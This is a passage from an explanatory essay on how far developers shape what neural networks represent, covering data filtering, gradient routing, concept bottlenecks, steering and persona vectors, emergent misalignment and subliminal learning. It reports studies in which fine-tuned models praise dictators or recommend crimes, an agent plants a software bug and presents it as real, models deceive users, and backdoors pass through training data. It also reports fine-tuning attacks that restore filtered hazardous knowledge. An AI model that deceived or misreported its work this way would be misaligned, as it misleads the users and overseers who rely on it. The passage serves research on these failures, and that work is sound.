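Landau and Keren favour theories that tie a representation's content to its function. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a state can get its function from learning and successful use, so an artificial system needs no evolutionary history. Researchers would have to show how later parts of the network use the state and how it contributes to success or failure. They can get some of that evidence from interventions, but not from similarity scores. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they can't literally converge to the table of co-occurrences in the idealised proof, because that table is a set of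 statistics and not a representation.

These objections count mainly against the claim that networks recover reality itself. Landau and Keren allow for a weaker claim, that networks converge on the statistics of whatever generates their data. Even this weaker claim raises the question of how much of a network's representations developers choose.

### Whether convergence shows who decides

The best support for the role of data comes from experiments with artificial languages. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created pairs of languages that shared higher-level grammar rules but had different words and lower-level rules, and trained a separate network on each language. The two networks formed similar representations of translated sentences in their middle layers, and the similarity increased as the languages shared more grammar.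 The researchers designed the shared grammar, but the networks' representations of it emerged during training.

However, both networks had the same kind of architecture and the same objective. The experiment shows that common structure in the data can make representations converge under those conditions, but not what happens when developers choose different architectures or objectives.

Comparisons of real models have a similar gap. The 204 pairs came from combining 12 language models with 17 image networks, all of them transformers. Koepke and colleagues say that coarse agreement is "expected from overlapping internet data". They also found that six language models arranged the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is some of the strongest agreement reported, but the models' developers had made many of the same choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge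 that researchers' preference for human-like systems, and for designs that suit the available chips, may have contributed to convergence.

A better test compares networks whose developers made different choices. The evidence on architecture is thin. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text from left to right with one that includes an encoder reading in both directions. The three were more similar to each other than to the fourth by one measure, CKA, but not by another, mutual nearest neighbours. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), networks trained to predict how a scene changes became more alike when they used features from image transformers, but not from a convolutional network.

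The objective seems to matter more for image networks. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 image networks on 23 collections of pictures. The training objective strongly affected how well the similarities on one collection predicted those on another, while architecture and size were not major factors. This measures how stable the similarities are, not how high. Shi and colleagues tested the objective more directly by training image networks with two losses that both reward similar representations for related inputs. Their theory predicted that, under ideal conditions, such networks would give each image the same neighbours and differ only in distances. In practice, all 64 pairs of networks failed even the neighbour test after training on 500,000 images.

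The learning rule can also matter. Shi and colleagues trained small linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs passed the neighbour test at any finite sample size. When the networks were trained with weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. Weight decay mattered less in larger image networks, where runs without it also agreed on neighbours once there were enough images.

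Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different collections of photographs had similar early layers but not similar later ones. A developer's choice of photographs therefore probably matters more for later features than for early ones such as edge detectors.

Similarity scores also don't show which directions a network uses to store information, because the scores stay the same when the activations are rotated. Doshi and colleagues therefore distinguish similarity from alignment, in which a network represents the same information along the same directions for two languages. A probe trained on one language then also works on the other. Their networks developed alignment only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the languages. Developers can thus encourage alignment through the data, even though they don't choose the directions.

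Convergence among networks built in similar ways doesn't show that developers have little influence, because a different recipe might have produced different representations. A developer who follows the usual recipe will probably get roughly the usual representations, which no single company chose. Researchers can find out what a different recipe produces only by trying one. In experiments described earlier, a different form of attention led a network to use the pizza algorithm instead of the clock, and training on repainted photographs made an image network rely on shape instead of texture.

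## Building chosen concepts into a network

Developers can get representations other than the usual ones by changing how they build and train a network. Leaving a subject out of the data gives them the least control, because training still determines how the network represents everything else. Constraints on the architecture rule out some representations, and a method called gradient routing lets developers choose which part of a network learns from which data. Developers have the most control when they specify the concepts themselves and require the network to compute its predictions from those concepts.

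### Leaving a subject out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering a subject out of the training text would keep a language model from learning it. They chose biology related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model, and changed only the filtering.

One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a shorter final phase. A milder filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final phase and kept almost half of them, so the blocklist alone probably removed a lot of harmless biology.

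The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scored each answer separately, so a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering also lowered multiple-choice scores, but not as much as circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Filtering didn't noticeably hurt performance on other subjects.

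Filtering held up better than the other methods when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the forbidden subject over 10,000 steps. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. However, the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer.

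Filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. Training on deliberately false biology didn't improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. It seems easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to put a particular false belief in.

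Developers can also filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge this way and lost less of the neighbouring knowledge they wanted to keep than with document filtering. They labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, then trained a classifier that needed less computing to do the labelling. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. For the largest they trained, reaching a given level of medical knowledge would take about 7,000 times as much computing as without filtering.

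Developers filter training data to keep some knowledge out of a network, but filtering doesn't add concepts they have chosen. Representations of cells, viruses and laboratories still emerge from the remaining text. Both studies measured what models could do, which provides little evidence about what those representations look like. Still, removing whole documents is much more thorough than the edit to word counts that failed to remove the circle of months, and technical facts about a virus probably leave fewer traces in other text than the seasons do.

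### Constraints on the architecture

Developers can guarantee some properties by building them into the architecture, whereas choosing the training data only makes those properties more likely. Convolution is the standard example. In the earlier example, moving an edge by one pixel changed three neurons' activations from 2.1, 2.1 and 0 to 0, 2.1 and 2.1. If the next step is max pooling, which keeps only the largest of the three, later layers receive 2.1 in both cases.

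Pooling makes a network less sensitive to small shifts in an image even when its filters are random and untrained, because the effect comes from the arithmetic. Training on shifted copies of photographs only makes the network more likely to give similar answers for them. Most networks pool over small areas, so the tolerance to shifts builds up over several layers and is never perfect. Developers build in this tolerance, but training determines whether a filter detects edges, fur or wheels.

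*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a more recent constraint, meant to make networks easier to understand. OpenAI researchers trained language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero. The pentagon from an earlier section suggests why this might help. Storing its five features in two neurons takes nine non-zero weights, because all but one of the features need a connection to both neurons. Giving each feature its own neuron takes only five, so a limit on non-zero weights favors separate neurons when there are enough of them.

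The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Switching off only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. This suggests that the network had no independent backup for the task, an advantage over the tiny XOR network, which had 85 valid circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

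The 16-fold figure compares models that predict text about equally well, so it doesn't reflect the loss of capability from sparsity. A network that can use only a small share of its weights will generally predict worse than an unrestricted network of the same size, so a sparse model has to be larger to predict as well. "Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable" says only that such models retain "some language modeling capability". The experiments also involved simple behaviours, so they don't show that a sparse model could match a leading commercial one and still be readable.

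OpenAI's researchers have tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. Linear maps translate the activations of one model into those of the other, so that a mixture of layers from both still predicts text well. If this works on larger models, people could study the sparse model to learn about the one they use.

In a weight-sparse model, developers cap the number of nonzero weights and train the model to form small circuits. Training determines which weights stay nonzero, which features form, and what steps each circuit carries out.

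### Choosing where knowledge goes

With gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced, developers keep a subject in the training data but confine what the network learns from it to one region. Suppose they want a network to store its knowledge of virology only in neuron B, so that they can remove it later:

1. They label each training passage as virology or general text.
2. They run a virology passage through the network and calculate the gradients as usual. Suppose that lowering the loss calls for adding 0.3 to one of neuron A's weights and 0.4 to one of neuron B's.
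3. They multiply these changes by a mask, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. A's weight stays the same, and B's rises by 0.4.
4. For general text they use the opposite mask.
5. After training, they set B's weights to zero.

In practice, the region contains many neurons. The original method usually masks the gradients of activations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead masks the gradients of the weights, because blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation changes the signal that reaches every earlier layer, which disrupts the rest of the training. Blocking it there also fails to protect the weights that lead out of the neuron, so the network could still store some virology in them. The newer method also sets the region's weights to zero whenever the network processes general text, so the rest of the network learns to work without the region before anyone removes it.

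*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment that used masks to keep memorised passages apart from general knowledge. It reports that the network performed worse than a normal one even before anyone removed the memorisation neurons, and that removing them did further damage. The paper suggests that the network was worse to begin with because networks need some neurons that learn from all the data. A developer who separates parts of a network too strictly may prevent it from combining what those parts learn.

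*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies routing to a mixture-of-experts model, which already consists of separate sub-networks. Developers designate some experts for hazardous text and freeze everything that all tokens share, such as attention. Hazardous text then changes only the designated experts and the router, the part that chooses experts for each token. On general text, the developers set the designated experts' scores to minus infinity, so the router can't choose them. Only the other experts process this text, and any hazardous knowledge they already hold is meant to fade because nothing reinforces it.

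A practical advantage of routing over filtering is that one training run produces two models. A company could give trusted virologists the complete network and everyone else the version without the region. Developers specify where the network stores its virology and train it to keep that knowledge separate, but they don't choose the representations inside the region. Those emerge as they would elsewhere, so a developer who knows where the virology is stored may still not know how the network represents a virus.

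### A layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose the concepts. Koh and colleagues formalised the design in 2020. The first part of the network, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept on a list, and the second part, f, uses only those scores to predict the answer:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

As an example, a network has to tell Samoyeds from white wolves, and its developers have chosen three concepts. The second part multiplies each concept score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 3:

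| Concept | Score from the photograph | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| White coat | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Curled tail | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Collar | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

The total is 5.1 − 3 = 2.1, which the function σ turns into a probability of 89% that the animal is a Samoyed. The largest contribution comes from the tail. If a person sees in the photograph that the tail hangs down, they can change its score to 0, which lowers the total to −1.1 and the probability to 25%. An ordinary image network is harder to correct.

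Developers need training photographs with labels for every concept as well as for the animal. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, developers train the first part and then use its scores to train the second. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the loss combines errors in the concepts with errors in the answer.

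Developers write in the list of concepts and the rule that the answer depends only on the concepts' scores. They train the network to produce those scores, but how its first part recognises a curled tail is still emergent, and the design doesn't prevent it from using a shortcut. For example, a bottleneck with the concept "enlarged heart" could rely on a hospital's metal marker, just as the pneumonia networks could have.

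A short list of concepts can also leave out something the answer depends on. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Three concepts are not enough to identify a Samoyed seen from the front with no collar, although an ordinary network might recognize the dog by the shape of its face.

### Leakage

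When the list of concepts is short, a network can encode extra information in the concept scores, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that many of the Samoyeds in the training photographs are lying on sofas, none of the wolves are, and "sofa" is not on the list. In joint training, the network can lower its loss by giving Samoyeds a score of 0.95 for "curled tail" when there is a sofa and 0.75 when there isn't. Both scores correctly indicate that the tail is curled, so the accuracy of the concept labels doesn't change. But the difference of 0.2, multiplied by the weight of 4, adds 0.8 to the total. With the other two scores unchanged, the probability of Samoyed rises from 87% to 94%, and the explanation attributes the sofa's effect to the tail.

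*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a real model, trained to recognise men, that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Similarly, if a lender left age off its list of concepts, training might produce a score for "stable income" that also depends on age, and an applicant could not tell this from the explanation.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the predictions worse. One test uses concepts that should be nearly irrelevant to the answer. Researchers train one classifier to predict the answer from those concepts' true labels and another to predict it from the network's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts.

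Researchers have found leakage in both joint and sequential training. Independent training prevents the second part from learning a hidden code, since that part never receives the network's scores during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to round each score to 0 or 1 before using it. In the example, 0.75 and 0.95 would both become 1. Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage, however. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some occurs even with yes-or-no concepts.

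More flexible designs tend to leak more. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for other information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. It reports 0.052 for the standard design and 0.098 for concept embeddings, though from only one training run of each. A third design scored 0.002, but a low leakage score means little unless the prediction depends on the concepts, and this design predicts the answer from the image instead.

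Some developers deliberately let information bypass the bottleneck by adding a side channel, which gives the second part an unrestricted representation of the input along with the concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that accuracy can drop substantially without such a channel. A side channel is easier to measure than a hidden code, but the information it carries isn't labeled with named concepts.

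### Steerling-8B

Listing the concepts a language model needs is much harder than listing those needed to tell dogs from wolves. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, like tokenization or attention, and observes that research on language models has only recently begun to do so. The largest attempt described here is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight base model from the company Guide Labs.

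Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain the design. A transformer processes the text as usual, but its final activations h don't go directly to the output. Instead, the model calculates how strongly each concept is present, between 0 and 1, and builds a replacement by adding up the concepts' vectors in those proportions:

h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ.

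Here kᵢ is the strength of a concept that developers have named and Kᵢ is its vector, while uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same for an unnamed concept. The output layer scores each possible token by taking the dot product of h̄ with that token's own vector, so every concept makes a separate contribution to the score:

contribution = strength × (concept vector · token vector).

If a legal concept has a strength of 0.9 and its vector has a dot product of 2 with the vector for "court", the concept adds 1.8 to the score for "court". Setting the strength to zero removes exactly 1.8 from that score. To do the same with an ordinary model, researchers would first have to train a sparse autoencoder and accept its reconstruction error.

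An annotation system labels each chunk of training text with the named concepts it contains, but not with the words where they occur. If a concept's strengths at the tokens in a chunk are p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

With strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 0.93. Training pushes the number towards 1 if the chunk has the label. The label doesn't specify which tokens carry the concept, so the network learns this during training. Another penalty discourages the named and unnamed parts from varying together, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

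According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the finished model has about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 that it discovered in training. A third channel, called the residual (separate from the residual stream), carries whatever the concepts miss. Removing it makes only a small difference on several benchmarks. On new text, the named and discovered concepts together account for more than 84% of the contributions to the token scores, so the share from concepts people chose must be smaller.

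Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists discovered concepts with recognizable meanings, including one for British spelling, one for typing errors, one for broken characters and one that covers "you" in six languages. Most of the discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named concepts. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, but the experiments with partly random autoencoders are a reason not to rely heavily on such ratings.

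Building chosen concepts into a network appears to reduce its capability moderately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. Ismail and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data, and the gap between them stayed small as the models grew. That comparison is more convincing because the models differed only in the layer. Neither result shows how the design would perform at the scale of today's leading models.

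It is less clear how much control the named concepts give. In Ismail and colleagues' design, training pushes the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out, so the named ones don't have to be sufficient on their own. The layer also has far more concepts than the transformer's activations have dimensions, which leaves room for unlabelled information. And because concept strengths are graded, a named concept can leak information, as "curled tail" can. The overlap penalty doesn't prevent this because it only compares the named part with the unnamed part.

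Steerling-8B's developers wrote in the concept names and the additive last step, and trained for the strengths and vectors of the named concepts. The discovered concepts, the residual and nearly everything the transformer does before the concept layer are emergent. Developers can calculate exactly how much a legal concept raised the score for "court". To explain why that concept was active, Ismail and colleagues estimate which words in the prompt influenced it, without identifying the steps in between.

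## Changing what a trained model represents

Most developers start from a trained model and change it, rather than build a network around concepts they have chosen. They can fine-tune the model, steer its activations while it runs, or edit particular weights. These methods mostly strengthen or weaken features the model already has. Because one feature usually affects many behaviours, a change aimed at one behaviour often alters others.

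### Steering with a difference of means

Researchers usually find a steering direction by comparing two sets of prompts. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. When researchers tell a model to flatter the user, its average activation at some layer is (5, 1). When they tell it to be frank, the average is (2, 5). The difference, v = (3, −4), is the steering vector. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as the subjects of the questions.

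To apply the vector, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the formula

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the average length of activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. Here ‖v‖ is 5. If μ is 10 and c is 0.2, the formula adds 2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, −1.6), so an activation of (4, 6) becomes (5.2, 4.4). The dot product of the activation with v/‖v‖, which shows how far it lies in the flattering direction, rises from −2.4 to −0.4. A negative c pushes the other way.

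The researchers then have to measure how this changes the answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 100 answers per trait to compute each vector, and discarded any that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. They steered the model on 20 different questions, and a second language model scored the new answers from 0 to 100. Developers who steer a model this way add only the push along a direction that the model formed in training.

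Steering a model along a direction may not produce the behaviour that the direction's name suggests. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model challenge users more often when a challenge was warranted. Steering against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, raised the rate of warranted challenges only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, but also raised the rate of unwarranted challenges from 1% to 5%.

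### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow training produced. Monitoring uses the same dot product as the example above. If the average dot product over a set of ordinary questions rises from −2.4 to −0.4 during fine-tuning, the training is making the model more inclined to flatter.

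Developers can also use a persona vector to limit such a change. In preventative steering, they add the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose the dot product starts at −2.4, but flattering training examples are easiest to predict when it is −0.4. If developers raise the dot product by 2 by adding the vector, the loss no longer pushes the weights to raise it. When they remove the vector, the dot product ideally returns to −2.4.

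Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three open models. Fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest preventative steering left sycophancy at 28–76% and hallucination at 70–95%, so it only partly worked. Coherence and general knowledge hardly changed, which is what earlier recommendations of the method had relied on. But steering with the hallucination vector greatly changed how often the models complied with harmful requests:

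| Model | Hallucination left after steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, unsteered | Harmful requests that succeeded, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This side effect was welcome but unintended. It may have occurred partly because training on made-up facts had weakened the models' refusals, and steering counteracted the damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which were inconsistent across safety tests. On Llama, successful harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in one test, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% in another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

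### Whether post-training creates features

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The first usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the fully post-trained assistant. Post-training reduced evil and sycophancy mainly at the stage where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers conclude that pretraining forms these personas and post-training adjusts their strength.

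That result shows that old directions survive, but not whether post-training also adds new ones. Researchers look for new features with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry has a separate direction in each model. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the entry appears to exist only in the assistant.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many such entries are not new. A standard crosscoder comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 entries that seemed new in the chat model. Its loss penalises the length of each direction, which can shrink a weak direction in the base model to zero. The base model may also represent the same concept through other entries. The researchers checked each entry by measuring how much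 of it they needed to reconstruct each model's activations. If the base model needs almost as much as the chat model, the entry isn't new.

A crosscoder that limits the number of active entries, instead of penalising their lengths, made far fewer of these mistakes. It still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions to the model and several reasons to refuse. So new features do appear, though this comparison covered only one middle layer of a small model.

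Post-training also changes when features become active. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space, the set of word-linked patterns described earlier, in a base model and its post-trained version. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the prompt gave a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it contained "safe". The base model's J-space contained "pain" and "feels" in both cases.

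The base model wrote similar answers to such prompts, but reactions like these tended to appear in its J-space only once it began to answer. After post-training, the J-space also contained signs of the assistant's view of its own behaviour. When the model played another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared. When the researchers began its answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared. The model still went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, so a developer who read only those answers would have missed the conflict.

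### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

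Training targeted the flawed code but not the broader behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict this behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They produced the same effect by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then steered the model with each feature to see which ones affected misalignment.

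The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others represented sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model features for many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious one because doing so lowers the loss. The same character would also give malicious answers to other questions.

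OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that bad-advice training weakens other features. The feature that weakened most is normally active at the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Among a million web documents, those most closely tied to the features often contained stories about villains and domination. These persona features are emergent and probably come from ordinary writing about bad people.

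Nadaf tested more directly whether the relevant representation exists before the harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a careful one, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of directions. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions he had found to the original model, with no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

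This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used something already present, at least in this one model. But the removal was imprecise, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained on. The results also don't settle why training leads to broad misalignment instead of just the narrow behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn just the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open and warns that measured rates change substantially with the judge and the threshold.

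In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad training data, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but with code, it appeared only when 75% was bad. Further training quickly reversed the misalignment. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of the misaligned model's answers were still misaligned, and training on correct health advice worked almost as well.

Whether an educational framing protects against misalignment may depend on the model. When Nadaf fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on flawed code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% when the same code was presented as teaching material.

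### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a person can see that the training examples are bad. But a model can also acquire a trait from data that doesn't mention it, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

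*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a steering vector. The instruction to love owls has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding a vector to its activations. That vector also slightly changes the probability of each number. A student that learns to imitate the numbers can also learn the vector.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the teacher's vector, which is added to the activation, is (1, 2), and a token's score is the dot product of the activation with the token's vector. If "087" has the vector (0.1, 0), its score rises by 0.1. If "512" has (0, −0.05), its score falls by 0.1. Only the vector (1, 2) gives the student both changes. If "owl" has the vector (0, 1), its score rises by 2, though no training example contained the word. In another model, the numbers would have different vectors,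 so matching the same changes would probably lead to a vector unrelated to owls.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. When they reversed the student's change along the direction it had learned, more than half of its preference disappeared. For four of the 16 animals they tested, including raccoons and frogs, the vector couldn't steer the original model at all, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

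Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs, and much of the disagreement concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing requirements by restricting how the weights can change. For a table of 4,000 × 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning can adjust all 16 million separately, while a rank-1 adapter has only 8,000 adjustable numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

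Feng and colleagues found that this pattern came partly from unsuitable learning rates. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. Penalties that keep weight changes small, which developers often use to avoid side effects, also strengthened this one.

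The instructions that accompany a question can also affect whether a trained behavior appears. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, using a standard opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When the student was tested with the same instruction, 97.9% of its answers about animals mentioned a wolf, compared with 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. A developer who tested the model only with the Qwen instruction would have concluded that the training had no effect.

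Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied how closely the teacher and student were related. They counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much more likely those students were to name the animal. The results for versions of Pythia-160M were:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
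|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. The researchers also got the effect with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought insufficient. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, these still transmitted 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. At least in Pythia, then, much of the signal is in these frequencies, an ordinary statistical trace that a person reading the lists would not notice.

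Subliminal learning can occur through data other than numbers and can transfer traits other than animal preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and its preference for dolphins passed to the student almost as strongly when the text contradicted that preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, though success depended on the exact setup.

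Filtering data by content is therefore a poor defence against this problem, though it worked well for keeping a whole subject out of a model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that filtering did not prevent a misaligned teacher model from passing on its misalignment. Developers can still record which model produced their data and test that model for unwanted traits.

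### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Narrow training can also have broad effects that developers want. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of words it could say, training it to say certain things when asked might change how it thinks when it isn't asked. They called this method counterfactual reflection training and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5.

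1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random turn.
2. They added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be.
3. The original model wrote a reflection on the task, with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution (a document that sets out how Claude should behave) in front of it.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on the rest of the task.

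The tests never interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one, and the model had to continue from there with a progress report. Reflection training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. In another, the model's role came with a hidden instruction to deceive users, and the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

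Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in the J-space before the model answered. When the researchers removed 176 of the corresponding directions in the bug test, the trained model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore came from concepts that training had put in the J-space, although it targeted them only indirectly.

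The evidence from the role-play test is weaker. Removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on this test must have another cause.

### Editing, checking and finding side effects

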